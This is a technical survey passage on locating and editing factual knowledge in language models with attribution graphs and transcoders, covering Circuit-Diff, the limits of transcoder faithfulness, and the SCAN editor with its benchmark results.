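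Circuit-Diff had no real advantage over the plain ranking at lowering the old answer's score without the floor, and did worse with it. This is probably because features shared by both graphs also support "Paris". Switching off a feature that makes the model name a city lowers the score of "Paris" just as switching off a Paris feature does, so leaving out the shared features gains nothing. But the test measures only the old answer's score, not the effect on other prompts such as "The Louvre stands in the city of", where a ranking that picks features for cities in general might do more damage.

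Friedman and Song compared six scoring rules on 12 edits. Without the floor, Circuit-Diff's rule raised the new answer more than the plain ranking did on 9 to 11 of the edits, depending on how many features they clamped. Three of the other rules also multiply by $|\delta|$, and their results were indistinguishable from those of Circuit-Diff's rule. A rule that looked only at how a feature's outgoing edges had changed did no better than choosing features at random.

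Clamping one feature at a time, tested on 8 edits, gave less favorable results. Single features had little effect on the answer, and the plain ranking usually found the more effective ones. Circuit-Diff did better only at raising the new answer with the floor in place, and only when the list included at least the top 5%. So the evidence supports using the method to find groups of features, but gives much less support for using it to find a single feature to edit.

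### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In the preprint's main example, the features that disappeared were mostly at the final token in layers 15 to 25, where the model prepares its answer. Some were at the words "in the". Many of the features that appeared were at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, and others were in late layers at the final token.

Friedman and Song identified the features using public pages that list each feature's activating text and the tokens it promotes. The top lost feature, in layer 18, promotes French tokens and responds to "Grand Palais at Paris". Another lost feature responds to the Louvre. The top new feature, in layer 20, responds to phrases about places in Italy, and a new feature at the subject's last token promotes "Italy".

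Further down, the new features include one that promotes "Caesar" and "legion", one that responds to Romulus and Remus and one that responds to rival popes in Rome and Avignon. The lost features include one for the French Revolution and one for French port cities. The researchers conclude that the method finds the ideas surrounding a place as well as its name. Two other edits gave similar results. When they changed the Taj Mahal's religion from Islam to Christianity, a feature that promotes "Shah" and "Allah" disappeared, and one that promotes "Protestant" and "churches" appeared. When they changed the developer of the Pentium II from Intel to Microsoft, the new features included one that promotes "Windows".

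The lists are noisier than these examples suggest. The 15 highest-ranked lost features for the Eiffel Tower also include ones whose strongest examples concern Java, Philadelphia and Jerusalem, and the new features include one that responds most strongly to "Glasgow". A reader who knows that the edit replaced Paris with Rome will also easily see France and Italy in a list. A blind test, in which readers match lists of features to edits, would be better evidence.

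Even the convincing features correspond more to the answer than to the fact. The feature that responds to the Louvre presumably also helps the model answer questions about the Louvre, so editing it carries the same risk as editing the language features shared by the two Dutch speakers' circuits.

The losses were concentrated away from the subject's last token, "Tower". We might expect a feature linking the tower to Paris at that token, where Liu and colleagues found most of what distinguishes one edit from another. MEMIT may leave the old features there active and add something that keeps the later Paris features from activating.

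The new features also appear at "Tower" partly because of the method. MEMIT writes at the subject's last token in layers 3 to 10, so new features there show where the researchers made the change, not where the model would keep a true fact about Rome. Circuit-Diff is more useful for studying an edit than for planning the first one, because the fact has to be edited before the graphs can be compared. Friedman and Song intend it for auditing and debugging.

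### Features that track the write

Friedman and Song pooled the Eiffel Tower edit with the 24 others and counted how often each feature ranked among the top 15 gained or lost. Some features appeared in unrelated edits, but the layer 18 feature for French appeared in four edits, all about French facts, as one would expect of a feature that represents something about France.

By contrast, feature 12622 in layer 7 was in the top 15 for 12 of the 25 edits, and feature 8658 in layer 5 was in the top 15 for five. The text that activates them has no recognizable theme. Both are at the subject's last token, in the range of layers that MEMIT changes, and the researchers suggest that they respond to editing itself, whatever the fact. Feature 12622 was the second-highest new feature for the Paris to Rome edit, so a reader relying on the ranking alone would have counted it as part of the model's knowledge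 of Rome. The preprint's software reports how often each feature recurs so that users can discount such cases.

Independent evidence suggests that unrelated edits have something in common. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of weights that every ROME or MEMIT edit depends on. They trained a mask, which sets some of the weights in an edited layer to zero, on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 unseen edits. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the edited layer's weights made the old answer more probable than the new one again in 82% of cases. For MEMIT, zeroing 4.5% of one layer's weights did so in 74%. The results for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B were between 68% and 79%.

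Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made an edit, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that both editors write an exaggerated signal, which attention in later layers picks up instead of the old fact. If so, the model still holds the old fact, which would explain why the losses in the Eiffel Tower graphs were mostly at the final token. But they didn't study Gemma 2 2B or use transcoders, so nobody has shown that features 12622 and 8658 respond to this signal.

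### What a comparison of features leaves out

If attention carries much of an edit's effect, a list of transcoder features will leave that part out. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, made a similar before-and-after comparison without transcoders. They measured how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the log-probability of the old and new answers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, for ROME, MEMIT and two other editing methods. In successful edits, mainly attention in the middle and late layers promoted the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. This fits the circuits of Yao and colleagues, in which ROME adds the new information at the edited layer and attention heads then carry it to the last token.

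Cao and colleagues used their comparison to choose where to intervene. They adjusted the model's internal vectors in the middle and late layers while it ran, without changing its weights. On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, the new answer carried over to 93% of rephrasings, compared with 85% for an older method that adjusts only the last layer and 80% for ROME. On a second set of edits, which tests related facts, the two methods that adjust vectors had the same average score. This is some evidence that observing one edit can help choose where to make the next, although the researchers report the best range of layers for each model and dataset.

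An edited fact may also take a different route through the model from a fact learned in training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) examined which token GPT-2 XL favored after each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, a token connected with South Africa first reached the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is a single example with a different editor, but it points to a problem for Circuit-Diff. The features that appear after an edit may show how the model produces an edited answer but reveal little about how it recalls a true one. Comparing these features with the graph for a true fact about Rome, such as the location of the Colosseum, would help settle this.

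### How well the transcoder still fits

Circuit-Diff analyzes the edited model with a transcoder trained on the original. MEMIT changes the outputs of the MLP layers, but the transcoder still predicts what they would have been before the edit, and the difference goes into the error nodes. The change MEMIT makes at "Tower" therefore enters the graph as error, and only features in later layers respond to it. Features that read at layer 3 can't change, because no earlier layer was edited. This may be why the new features at "Tower" are in layers 7 to 10 and not throughout the edited range.

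Friedman and Song measured the damage in 20 trials with one edit each. On the edited prompt and its rephrasings, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. On neighboring prompts, neither score changed noticeably. The gap between the two drops suggests that features still account for most of the input at each step, but that paths traced further back end at error nodes much more often after the edit.

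For the Eiffel Tower, the replacement score after the edit was 0.49, so about half of the influence on "Rome" came from error nodes. The transcoder therefore fits worst on the prompts that the method compares. Some of the features that appeared may poorly describe what the edited model is doing, and the most important part of the change may have no feature. More edits make the fit worse, with the replacement score falling from 0.47 to 0.36 when one model held ten edited facts, so the researchers edited one fact at a time.

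They also tried training the transcoder further on the edited model, using Wikipedia text, but the replacement score barely recovered. One edit changes the model's behavior on ordinary text so little that the training had almost nothing to correct, and it stopped at the first check in all 20 trials. Training for longer could also change what the features respond to, in which case their public descriptions would no longer apply.

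Some changes to a model damage the fit less. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a test of sparse autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 2 2B. After the Wanda pruning method removed 30% of the model's weights, the share of variation that the autoencoders failed to explain rose from 26.7% to 28.3%. With a cruder method that removes the smallest weights, it rose to 36.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with replacement scores, but they suggest that features can remain usable after a mild enough change to the whole model.

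Another option is to train features on the change itself, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does for the difference between a base model and a version fine-tuned for reasoning. Its attribution graphs show how those features interact. Training features on an edit in the same way might let a researcher trace part of the error at "Tower". *Dynamic Weight Grafting* uses no features. It copies selected weights from a model fine-tuned on new facts into the original model to find which weights the model needs to recall those facts.

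## How faithfully the circuit describes the model

A transcoder fits a model imperfectly, and the fit gets worse after the model is edited. An attribution graph describes a replacement model built for one prompt, and that replacement can give the right answer while misrepresenting where the original model handles the fact. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to understand the model, but it may lead someone choosing where to edit to change the wrong place.

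### The share that comes from error nodes

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an answer comes from error nodes in Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained four cross-layer transcoders, each with 32,768 features in each of the model's 36 layers, and built graphs for the same 100 prompts. They used only prompts on which the model predicted the next token correctly and the token was not easy to guess.

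| How the transcoder limits active features | Active features per token | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top features across a training batch | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Top 360 across all layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

In the best case, error nodes supply about a tenth of the input at a typical step, but their contributions add up along each path, so 38% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes.

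The error also varies by layer. With ten active features per layer, the transcoder did not explain 5–12% of the variation in the first few layers' outputs, less than 4% in the last layer's, and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Experiments on older models traced much of factual recall to the middle layers. If the same is true of Qwen3, the transcoder is least accurate in the layers that matter most for editing facts.

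Adding features to a transcoder reduces its error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained share by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained share would take about 75 times as many features, though they tested only a fourfold range of feature counts. Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and still had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

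They attribute part of the error to dictionaries (a transcoder's full set of features) that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. This matters especially for facts, because a transcoder may well have features for the Eiffel Tower but none for an obscure mathematician. Information about the mathematician's native language would then reach the answer mostly through error nodes.

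Researchers also can't treat the error as harmless noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes earlier circuits that Marks and colleagues built from sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features depended on a remainder that researchers couldn't interpret.

The graph shows each error node's size, layer and position, and researchers can still test the features they did find by clamping them in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found mechanisms that passed such tests despite the error nodes. These results are good evidence for the features in a circuit, but they don't account for what the circuit leaves out. If part of the support for "Paris" passes through error nodes, an editor who changes only the features leaves that part in place.

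A transcoder with a higher replacement score doesn't always reconstruct the MLP layers more accurately. The JumpReLU transcoder in the table had the second-highest replacement score but the worst reconstruction, leaving 32% of the variation unexplained compared with 27% for the best one. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence.

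Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. An ordinary graph for a correct answer misses this suppression because the suppressed features are inactive. Someone adding a fact about an unfamiliar subject might therefore have to deal with features that don't appear in any graph of a successful answer.

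### What frozen attention hides

The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. For example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. The model needed the fact that the war ended in 1945 to choose that letter, but the graph did not show this fact.

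Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, which depends on the residual stream at the position that attends, $x_q$, and at the one it attends to, $x_k$. If both are sums of feature vectors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

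$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,\bigl(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j\bigr) + \text{terms with errors and biases}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the attending position, $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those of a feature at the other position, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. For example, if "of" in the Eiffel Tower prompt has a "name a city" feature with activation 2, "Tower" has a landmark feature with activation 3, and $W_{QK}$ links them with a strength of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A researcher can sort the pairs by size to see which features made the head attend to "Tower".

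The researcher also needs to know which heads carry each edge, which is hard with transcoders because two features may be many layers apart and the number of routes between them multiplies at every layer. If each layer has eight heads and information can also bypass them, ten layers allow 9¹⁰ routes, or about 3.5 billion. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This gives up the main advantage of transcoders, which is that they make the edges through MLP layers linear.

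In an experiment on factual knowledge, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected the model to recall the color and then compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and other heads did so when they didn't match. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

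So the link between bananas and yellow that the model used to check the statement was at least partly in its attention weights. A transcoder graph with frozen attention wouldn't show it. An MLP edit that changes the completion of "The color of a banana is" might also leave the answer to the yes-or-no question unchanged. Kamath and colleagues didn't edit facts, so this is untested.

The method explains each position's score but doesn't automatically show why one position scored higher than the others. It also inherits the error nodes. In the World War II example, it found features for a correct answer that directed attention to the right option, but error nodes hid much of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

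Others have tried to make attention itself sparse. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines transcoders with a sparse replacement for attention layers. In a two-layer model, the combination produced a complete graph of how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too small to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from identified features and reports how much of each score remains unexplained.

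Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead of the method of analysis. They trained OLMo-7B further with a penalty on attention connections until only 0.44% of them remained active, while its prediction loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks then needed up to four times fewer attention heads, and it became easier to tell which heads carried an edge between transcoder features. This matters for editing because the circuits belong to the retrained model, and the original may recall the same fact differently.

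### The same output by another route

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data may compute the MLP layer's output differently from the layer itself. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The layer to be copied returns the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that activated on this input and produced the whole output for it. Using one feature instead of three lowered the sparsity penalty, but the original layer doesn't treat this input specially.

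The same thing could happen with a famous fact. Text about the Eiffel Tower often mentions Paris, so a transcoder might learn one feature for the combination even if the model assembles the answer from several parts. That feature would look like an ideal place to edit. Nobody has shown that this happens in a language model, and Olah describes his note as very preliminary.

He also points out that a transcoder has little room to use a different method from the layer's, because it has to match the layer's output after a single nonlinear step. In the toy example, penalizing differences in how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input also helped, by removing the memorized feature.

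Cross-layer transcoders have more room to stray because a feature in an early layer can write directly to all later ones. Lange and colleagues (2026), whose work also appears on the website of the ICML conference as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer model by hand to see what would happen. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

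$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, where $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ are outputs of the first layer. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $c$ and $d$ also differ, the sum $e + f + g + h$ is 2 and $i = 1$. If they are equal, the sum is 1 and $i = 0$.

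The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned the two steps, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer one never activated a feature in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly from them. A circuit drawn from it would leave out the second step, even though cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the model.

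This happens because the training loss penalizes activating another feature much more than letting an active feature write to another layer. The usual penalty uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, so writing to nine layers with equally long vectors incurs about √9 = 3 times the penalty of writing to one. Using nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty.

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in each layer. They also compared released transcoders of both kinds for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts. Features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the top answer in the cross-layer transcoder, while the contribution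 was spread evenly across layers in the per-layer ones.

Per-layer and cross-layer graphs can also differ on the same prompt. The MIT software license contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Per-layer graphs for the word "sell" included late features for present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features made Gemma predict "selling". The researchers found no matching features in the cross-layer graph, so the answer looked like pure memorization there.

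If a cross-layer transcoder treated facts this way, a graph for the Eiffel Tower might connect the tower's name almost directly to "Paris". The editor would then choose features in the first layers even if the model retrieved the city much later. SCAN uses per-layer transcoders, which avoid this shortcut, but Circuit-Diff uses a cross-layer one.

One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on numbers other than +1 and −1. Lange welcomed the test but replied that two different mechanisms can agree on every input. That is true, and editing requires more than matching outputs, because an editor also needs to know what happens when a particular layer changes. Another reader said that the license example shows only that the transcoder missed one feature. Lange answered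 that the loss encourages the transcoder to miss such features.

The evidence from real models is weaker than the toy result, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how Gemma produces the license text, so the cross-layer graph could be the accurate one. Some cross-layer circuits do keep intermediate steps, such as Texas in the Dallas example.

In an independent check, Zhuo and colleagues found that their best transcoder activated 13.8 features per token in layer 3 of Qwen3-8B-Base, more than the low error there would call for, and only 0.9 in the last layer. They also attribute this to early features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. But the number was highest in layer 16, so the transcoder still used many features mid-network. The bias seems real, but its strength varies with the model and the training method.

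Changing features in the original model tests for all of these problems at once. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The differences grew with each further layer, and the replacement predicted the size of the effects especially poorly. Larger transcoders did somewhat worse. A graph may therefore describe a feature's effects on nearby layers well but be a poor basis for predicting how much changing the feature will alter an answer many layers later.

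### Different training runs, different features

The number and meaning of the features found for a fact depend partly on how researchers trained the transcoder. Choosing a few features for that fact therefore assumes a definite set that the model may not have.

The transcoder's size is one reason. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature responded to only some of the prompts. Features became more specialized as the transcoder grew, which is called feature splitting. Someone editing the model might change one feature that promotes "Paris" after a question about landmarks but leave others that promote it after differently worded questions.

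Splitting can also happen within one prompt. In the acronym example, three features for "digital" were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different spellings or contexts, and all three helped to produce the letter D. If five features each add 1 to the score of "Paris", turning off two of them leaves 60% of their combined effect. Friedman and Song also blame splitting for the weak effects they saw when they clamped one feature at a time.

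A feature can be too broad as well as too narrow. The group of features for Michael Jordan in the 18-layer model included one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues kept it because it contributed to the answer "basketball". Including such a feature in a diagram does no harm, but changing its output could also affect text about synergy.

The features learned can also depend on the random starting values used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in these values. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the 131,000 features appeared in both runs. Transcoders may be more or less stable, but if they behave similarly, a feature that seems specific to one fact might not exist in a second transcoder for the same model.

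The rule that limits active features also has a large effect. In the experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, 41% of the JumpReLU transcoder's features did not activate during roughly the last 8 million training tokens, compared with about 3% for the transcoders that keep the top features. The number of active features per layer ranged from 1.35 to 28.49 with JumpReLU, but was always ten with the rule that keeps the top ten in each layer. Counts of a circuit's features in each layer, such as SCAN's, may therefore partly reflect the training method.

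The usual remedy is to work with groups of similar features, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they clamp features. Grouping makes an edit less precise, though, which weakens the case for using features. Two transcoders could also divide the same information differently and still lead to the same layer and token position, so the choice of layer and position should be more reliable than the choice of individual features. Researchers could check both choices by repeating the search with a second transcoder.

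### Two facts about one subject

The earlier comparison of circuits for rephrased prompts did not show whether stable features at the subject's last token represent a particular fact or only the subject. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed *RAVEL*, a benchmark that directly tests whether features separate one fact about a subject from another.

The test uses two subjects that differ in several attributes. A researcher runs the model on a prompt about Paris but replaces some of its internal values with those from a prompt about Tokyo. If the replaced values encode only the country, the model should output Japan as Paris's country but still output Europe as its continent. A method has to pass both parts because it could change the country by replacing every value, or preserve the continent by replacing none.

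Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied this test to the country and continent of cities in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They compared four sparse autoencoders and, for each one, trained a mask that selects which features to replace. As a baseline, they used the individual entries of the model's hidden vectors, which they call neurons. The autoencoders struggled to match even this baseline.

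None of the autoencoders came close to distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the hidden vectors by training on examples of the desired change. The learned directions separated country from continent much better than the autoencoders' features did. So the model did hold the information needed to separate them, even though a country determines its continent, and the autoencoders' features divided that information in the wrong places.

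That experiment used early autoencoders and a small model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, reached a similar conclusion on newer models. Distributed alignment search did best at locating particular variables in hidden vectors, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the vectors' own entries.

Both results concern sparse autoencoders. Transcoder features might separate facts better, because an MLP layer may add a city's country and continent in separate steps. But transcoder training doesn't reward this separation either. If the country and continent usually appear together, one feature that writes both incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two separate features.

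### Circuits made of neurons

One way to avoid reconstruction error is to use the MLP layer's own neurons. Their weighted output vectors add up to exactly what the layer writes, so the graph needs no error nodes. Neurons also don't require a separate training run, and each one has its own column in $W_{out}$ that an editor can change.

Arora and colleagues took this approach in 2026 with ADAG, a system for describing attribution graphs. According to Friedman and Song, it records which input tokens affect each neuron and which answers the neuron promotes. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes and scores a label for each group. ADAG also works with other units, such as transcoder features, so researchers could use it to compare neurons and transcoder features on the same prompts.

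A graph of neurons is inexact in some respects. A neuron responds nonlinearly to its input, so a gradient-based method estimates its effect near the values on one prompt, and the estimate may fail for a large change. The earlier questions about attention remain. The graph also has many more active units, and if researchers drop the weakly active neurons to make it readable, those neurons' contributions become error again.

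Ameisen and colleagues tested this tradeoff by keeping only neurons above a chosen activation. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than these neurons on measures of accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. This is consistent with the results on countries and continents, where features had no advantage, because a feature can be easier to describe than a neuron and still combine two facts that an editor needs to keep apart.

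## Choosing edit sites from the circuit: SCAN

SCAN (Sparse Circuit Anchored Neuron) uses attribution graphs to edit facts. It comes from the March 2026 preprint by Liu and colleagues that contains the survey of 1,000 circuits. ROME and MEMIT write every edit into weights that other facts also use, so damage can build up over a long series of edits. SCAN leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each edit, it stores new output vectors for some of the features in the fact's circuit and uses them only on prompts with a similar circuit.

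After 1,000 edits, SCAN had a better balance of scores than any of the six editors Liu and colleagues compared it with. This is good evidence for choosing edit sites from a circuit only if the choice of features explains the result, and SCAN's gate may explain it instead. The gate is a test that decides for each prompt whether to apply an edit, and four of the six other editors don't have one.

### From a request to a stored edit

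To change a model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, SCAN first runs the unedited model on "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and builds the attribution graph for the old answer, "Paris". It then prunes the graph and keeps the features that are active at the subject's last token, "Tower". Liu and colleagues had found that most of the differences between the circuits for different edits are at this position.

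SCAN then trains new decoder vectors for these features by gradient descent to make "Rome" more probable. The encoder vectors stay the same, so training doesn't change which patterns the features respond to. If $f_i$ is the old decoder vector of feature $i$ and $\hat{f}_i$ the new one, SCAN adds

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\,(\hat{f}_i - f_i)$$

to the output of the original MLP layer, where $S$ is the set of selected features in that layer and $z_i(x)$ is a feature's activation. Clamping a feature changes its activation and keeps its decoder vector, whereas SCAN does the reverse.

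Liu and colleagues allowed edits in all layers and trained for 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.005. Their other main settings varied by model:

| Setting | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each layer's transcoder | 16,384 | 163,840 | 131,072 |
| Number of features | 200 | 300 | 450 |
| Node threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Edge threshold | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

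The thresholds for Gemma and Qwen are the defaults of the *circuit-tracer* library, according to its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Ameisen and colleagues chose them to make graphs readable, not for editing. An 80% threshold can remove relation features, but this matters less for SCAN because it discards most features outside the subject anyway.

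### A changed feature is an extra hidden unit

The original MLP layer returns the sum $\sum_j a_j w_j$, in which each neuron's activation $a_j$ multiplies its output vector $w_j$. If we write $\delta_i = \hat{f}_i - f_i$ for the change in a decoder vector, the edited layer returns

$$\sum_{j} a_j w_j \;+\; \sum_{i \in S} z_i\,\delta_i, \qquad z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

In both sums, each changed feature acts as one more neuron in the layer, with the feature's encoder vector $e_i$ as its input weights, $b_i$ as its bias and $\delta_i$ as its output weights. With a JumpReLU transcoder, the new neuron also has a threshold. With TopK, the equivalence is looser because a feature's activation also depends on how strongly other features respond.

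In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the MLP layer's output was (1.2, 2.9), and feature 1 had an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of (0, 3). Suppose training changes that decoder vector to (2, 1). The difference is (2, −2), so the layer's output becomes (3.2, 0.9). On a prompt where the feature's activation is only 0.2, the edit adds (0.4, −0.4). Where the feature is inactive, the edit adds nothing.

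This design keeps the transcoder's reconstruction error out of the model's output because the original layer still does all its own computation, including any part that the transcoder can't reproduce. But SCAN doesn't rewrite the stored fact. The weights that led to "Paris" are still there, and the added units have to outweigh their effect. Deleting the stored vectors brings back the old answer exactly, so edits are easy to undo, but SCAN is unsuitable for removing information from a model.

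The feature's old decoder vector also cancels out. The output depends only on $\delta_i$, which starts at zero for any $f_i$ if training begins with $\hat{f}_i = f_i$. A feature that promotes "Paris" and one that promotes "Java" would receive the same first update if they had the same activation. SCAN selects features by their contribution to the old answer, which depends on their decoder vectors, but then uses them only as detectors that control when and how strongly to write something new.

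Under plain gradient descent, each feature's share of the change is proportional to the square of its activation, $z_i^2$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at "Tower", the gradient for each $\delta_i$ is $z_i\,g$. Training therefore moves all the vectors in a layer in the same direction, each in proportion to its feature's activation, and the activation multiplies the vector again when the model runs. If two features have activations of 4 and 1, the first supplies 16/17, or 94%, of the change. A feature's influence on "Paris" affects whether SCAN selects it but not how much it contributes afterwards. These shares are exact only if the activations stay fixed during training, and some other training algorithms would divide the change more evenly.

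A single active feature is enough to add any vector $v$ at that position, by setting $\delta_i = v / z_i$. For the edit prompt, it therefore makes no difference in principle which active features SCAN uses within a layer. The choice matters for other prompts, where the activations may differ. But every prompt that begins with "The Eiffel Tower" has the same activations at "Tower", because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

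ROME's update also amounts to an extra unit, which adds the vector $\Lambda$ multiplied by $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}a$, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. This sum has no threshold, so it is rarely exactly zero, and every ROME edit slightly changes the layer's output on most text. SCAN's units are inactive on most tokens, so its edits should interfere with each other less.

It wouldn't remove the problem, though. The Gemma 2 2B transcoders have about 426,000 features in total. If each edit changed 200 of them and all the edits were always on, 1,000 edits would make 200,000 changes to features that also respond to other text. SCAN therefore needs a way to keep most edits off.

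### How the gate opens

For each new prompt, SCAN builds a circuit and compares its features with the set stored for each edit. It applies an edit if the two sets have a Jaccard score above 0.25.

Suppose the stored set for the Eiffel Tower has 10 features and the new prompt's set has 12, with 5 in common. Together they contain 10 + 12 − 5 = 17 different features, so the score is 5/17 = 0.29 and the gate opens. With only 4 in common, the score would be 4/18 = 0.22, so the gate would stay closed and the unedited model would answer.

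The score also can't be higher than the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. If a new prompt has 45 features, a stored set of 10 can score at most 10/45 = 0.22, so the gate stays closed even if all ten stored features are present. The pruning threshold affects how many features each circuit keeps, and therefore when the gate opens.

In a benchmark, researchers know the subject of the edit and can look up its last token. A user's question has no marked subject and may contain several names or only a pronoun, so a system that compares features at the subject's last token would first have to find that token.

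### Scores after 1,000 edits

Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then tested all of them. The six other editors include simple fine-tuning of the last layer, MEMIT, and RECT, which limits how much each weight can change relative to its size. The remaining three did best:

- *AlphaEdit* (2024) builds on MEMIT but restricts weight changes to directions that should not disturb the model's existing knowledge.
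- *MELO* (2023) trains small add-on weight matrices and switches them on when the model's internal vector for a prompt is close enough to those of earlier edits.
- GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*, stores an internal vector from each edit prompt and replaces a layer's output when a new prompt's vector falls within a set distance of it.

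The table gives reliability, generalization and locality on CounterFact, in percent.

| Editor | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100 / 89.3 / 92.0 | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 | 100 / 86.7 / 95.1 |
| MELO | 69.9 / 42.0 / 45.6 | 88.0 / 32.5 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 59.7 / 48.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 55.4 / 18.4 / 32.6 | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 | 97.7 / 39.6 / 45.9 |
| GRACE | 100 / 0.4 / 99.8 | 100 / 0.7 / 100 | 100 / 1.0 / 99.8 |

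GRACE gave the right answer to the edit prompts and hardly ever changed its answers about neighboring subjects, but its edits almost never carried over to rephrasings. AlphaEdit and MELO lost both generalization and locality. MEMIT, which is not in the table, scored below 10% on all three measures for every model. SCAN was the only editor with high scores on all three. It also scored 99.1%, 82.6% and 92.4% on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

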